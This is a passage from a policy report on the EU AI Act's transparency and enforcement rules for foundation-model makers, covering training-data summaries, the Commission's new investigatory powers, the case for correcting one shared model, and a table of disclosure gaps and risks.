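The law requires makers of foundation models to tell companies that build on them what type of data they used for training, where it came from and how they selected it. This could help those companies work out which inputs are likely to be unfamiliar to the model, although the law also lets makers protect trade secrets.

The public summary is less useful for this purpose. Its main aim is to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, makers that collect data online have to list the websites that supplied the most data. Such a list might show that a model learned from a large photo-sharing site, but not how many of the pictures were sketches.

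Compliance began slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched exhaustively up to 12 January 2026 and found only five summaries, none from a major provider (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The duty had applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

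### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another asking more than 30 companies for missing training summaries and details of their copyright compliance. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) instead gives "more than thirty" as the total for both sets. Such requests can lead to a formal investigation but are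 not findings of a violation.

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself. These tests could be more informative than documentation alone, because examiners could choose inputs that the maker had not prepared for. However, the AI Office may not have enough staff to do this. Lawfare cites a report by Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

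Companies that build on a model can complain about its maker through a dedicated channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A company that never received the required documentation can therefore file a complaint, but it may still not get the information.

### Correcting a flaw once for everyone

Defenders of shared models argue that one well-tested model is easier to make safe than hundreds of separate ones. Suppose 100 companies each have €10,000 for testing. Each can afford only a brief check of its own model, but if they share one, they can spend €1 million testing it, and a flaw that one company finds can be corrected for all of them. A regulator also has one maker to examine instead of 100. The 2021 Stanford report similarly describes the leverage that comes from improving a shared foundation.

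The pathology models give some support to this argument. Any laboratory can use the two corrected models that Waiv released, though it still has to retrain its classifier on the new features and check the result. The maker of a closed model can correct it centrally, but a change that helps most users may break a system that relied on the old behaviour. All 13 companies in the transparency index published a change log, but six did not disclose how they number and retire versions of their models.

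Open weights change this trade-off because users can avoid an unwanted update, but the maker cannot correct copies they have already downloaded. A regulator would have the same difficulty recalling those copies. With any shared model, many systems may make the same errors until they are corrected. The defenders' argument is strongest when the maker tests thoroughly, outsiders can check the tests, and adapters learn what has changed. Only three of the 13 companies published evaluations of how well their safety measures work, so adapters often have to trust the maker about the quality of a correction.

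### Other risks from the 2021 report

Bommasani and colleagues also discussed misuse, effects on workers, energy use, copyright and the unequal distribution of benefits.

| Risk | Recent finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An open-weight model, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
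| Labour | Companies disclosed an average of 29% of the requested information about who uses their models and in which products | Wan and colleagues |
| Energy | Ten of 13 companies disclosed no key information about the environmental impact of building their models | Wan and colleagues |
| Copyright | Anthropic settled one lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion in 2025 | Wan and colleagues |
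| Unequal benefit | No company published detailed statistics on how much people use its main model | Wan and colleagues |

The findings on labour, energy and unequal benefit measure how much information is missing, not how much harm is done. Without figures on use, researchers cannot easily tell which workers a model affects or which countries benefit from it. Meta published an estimate of 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training its main model, but this excludes the energy used to run the model afterwards.
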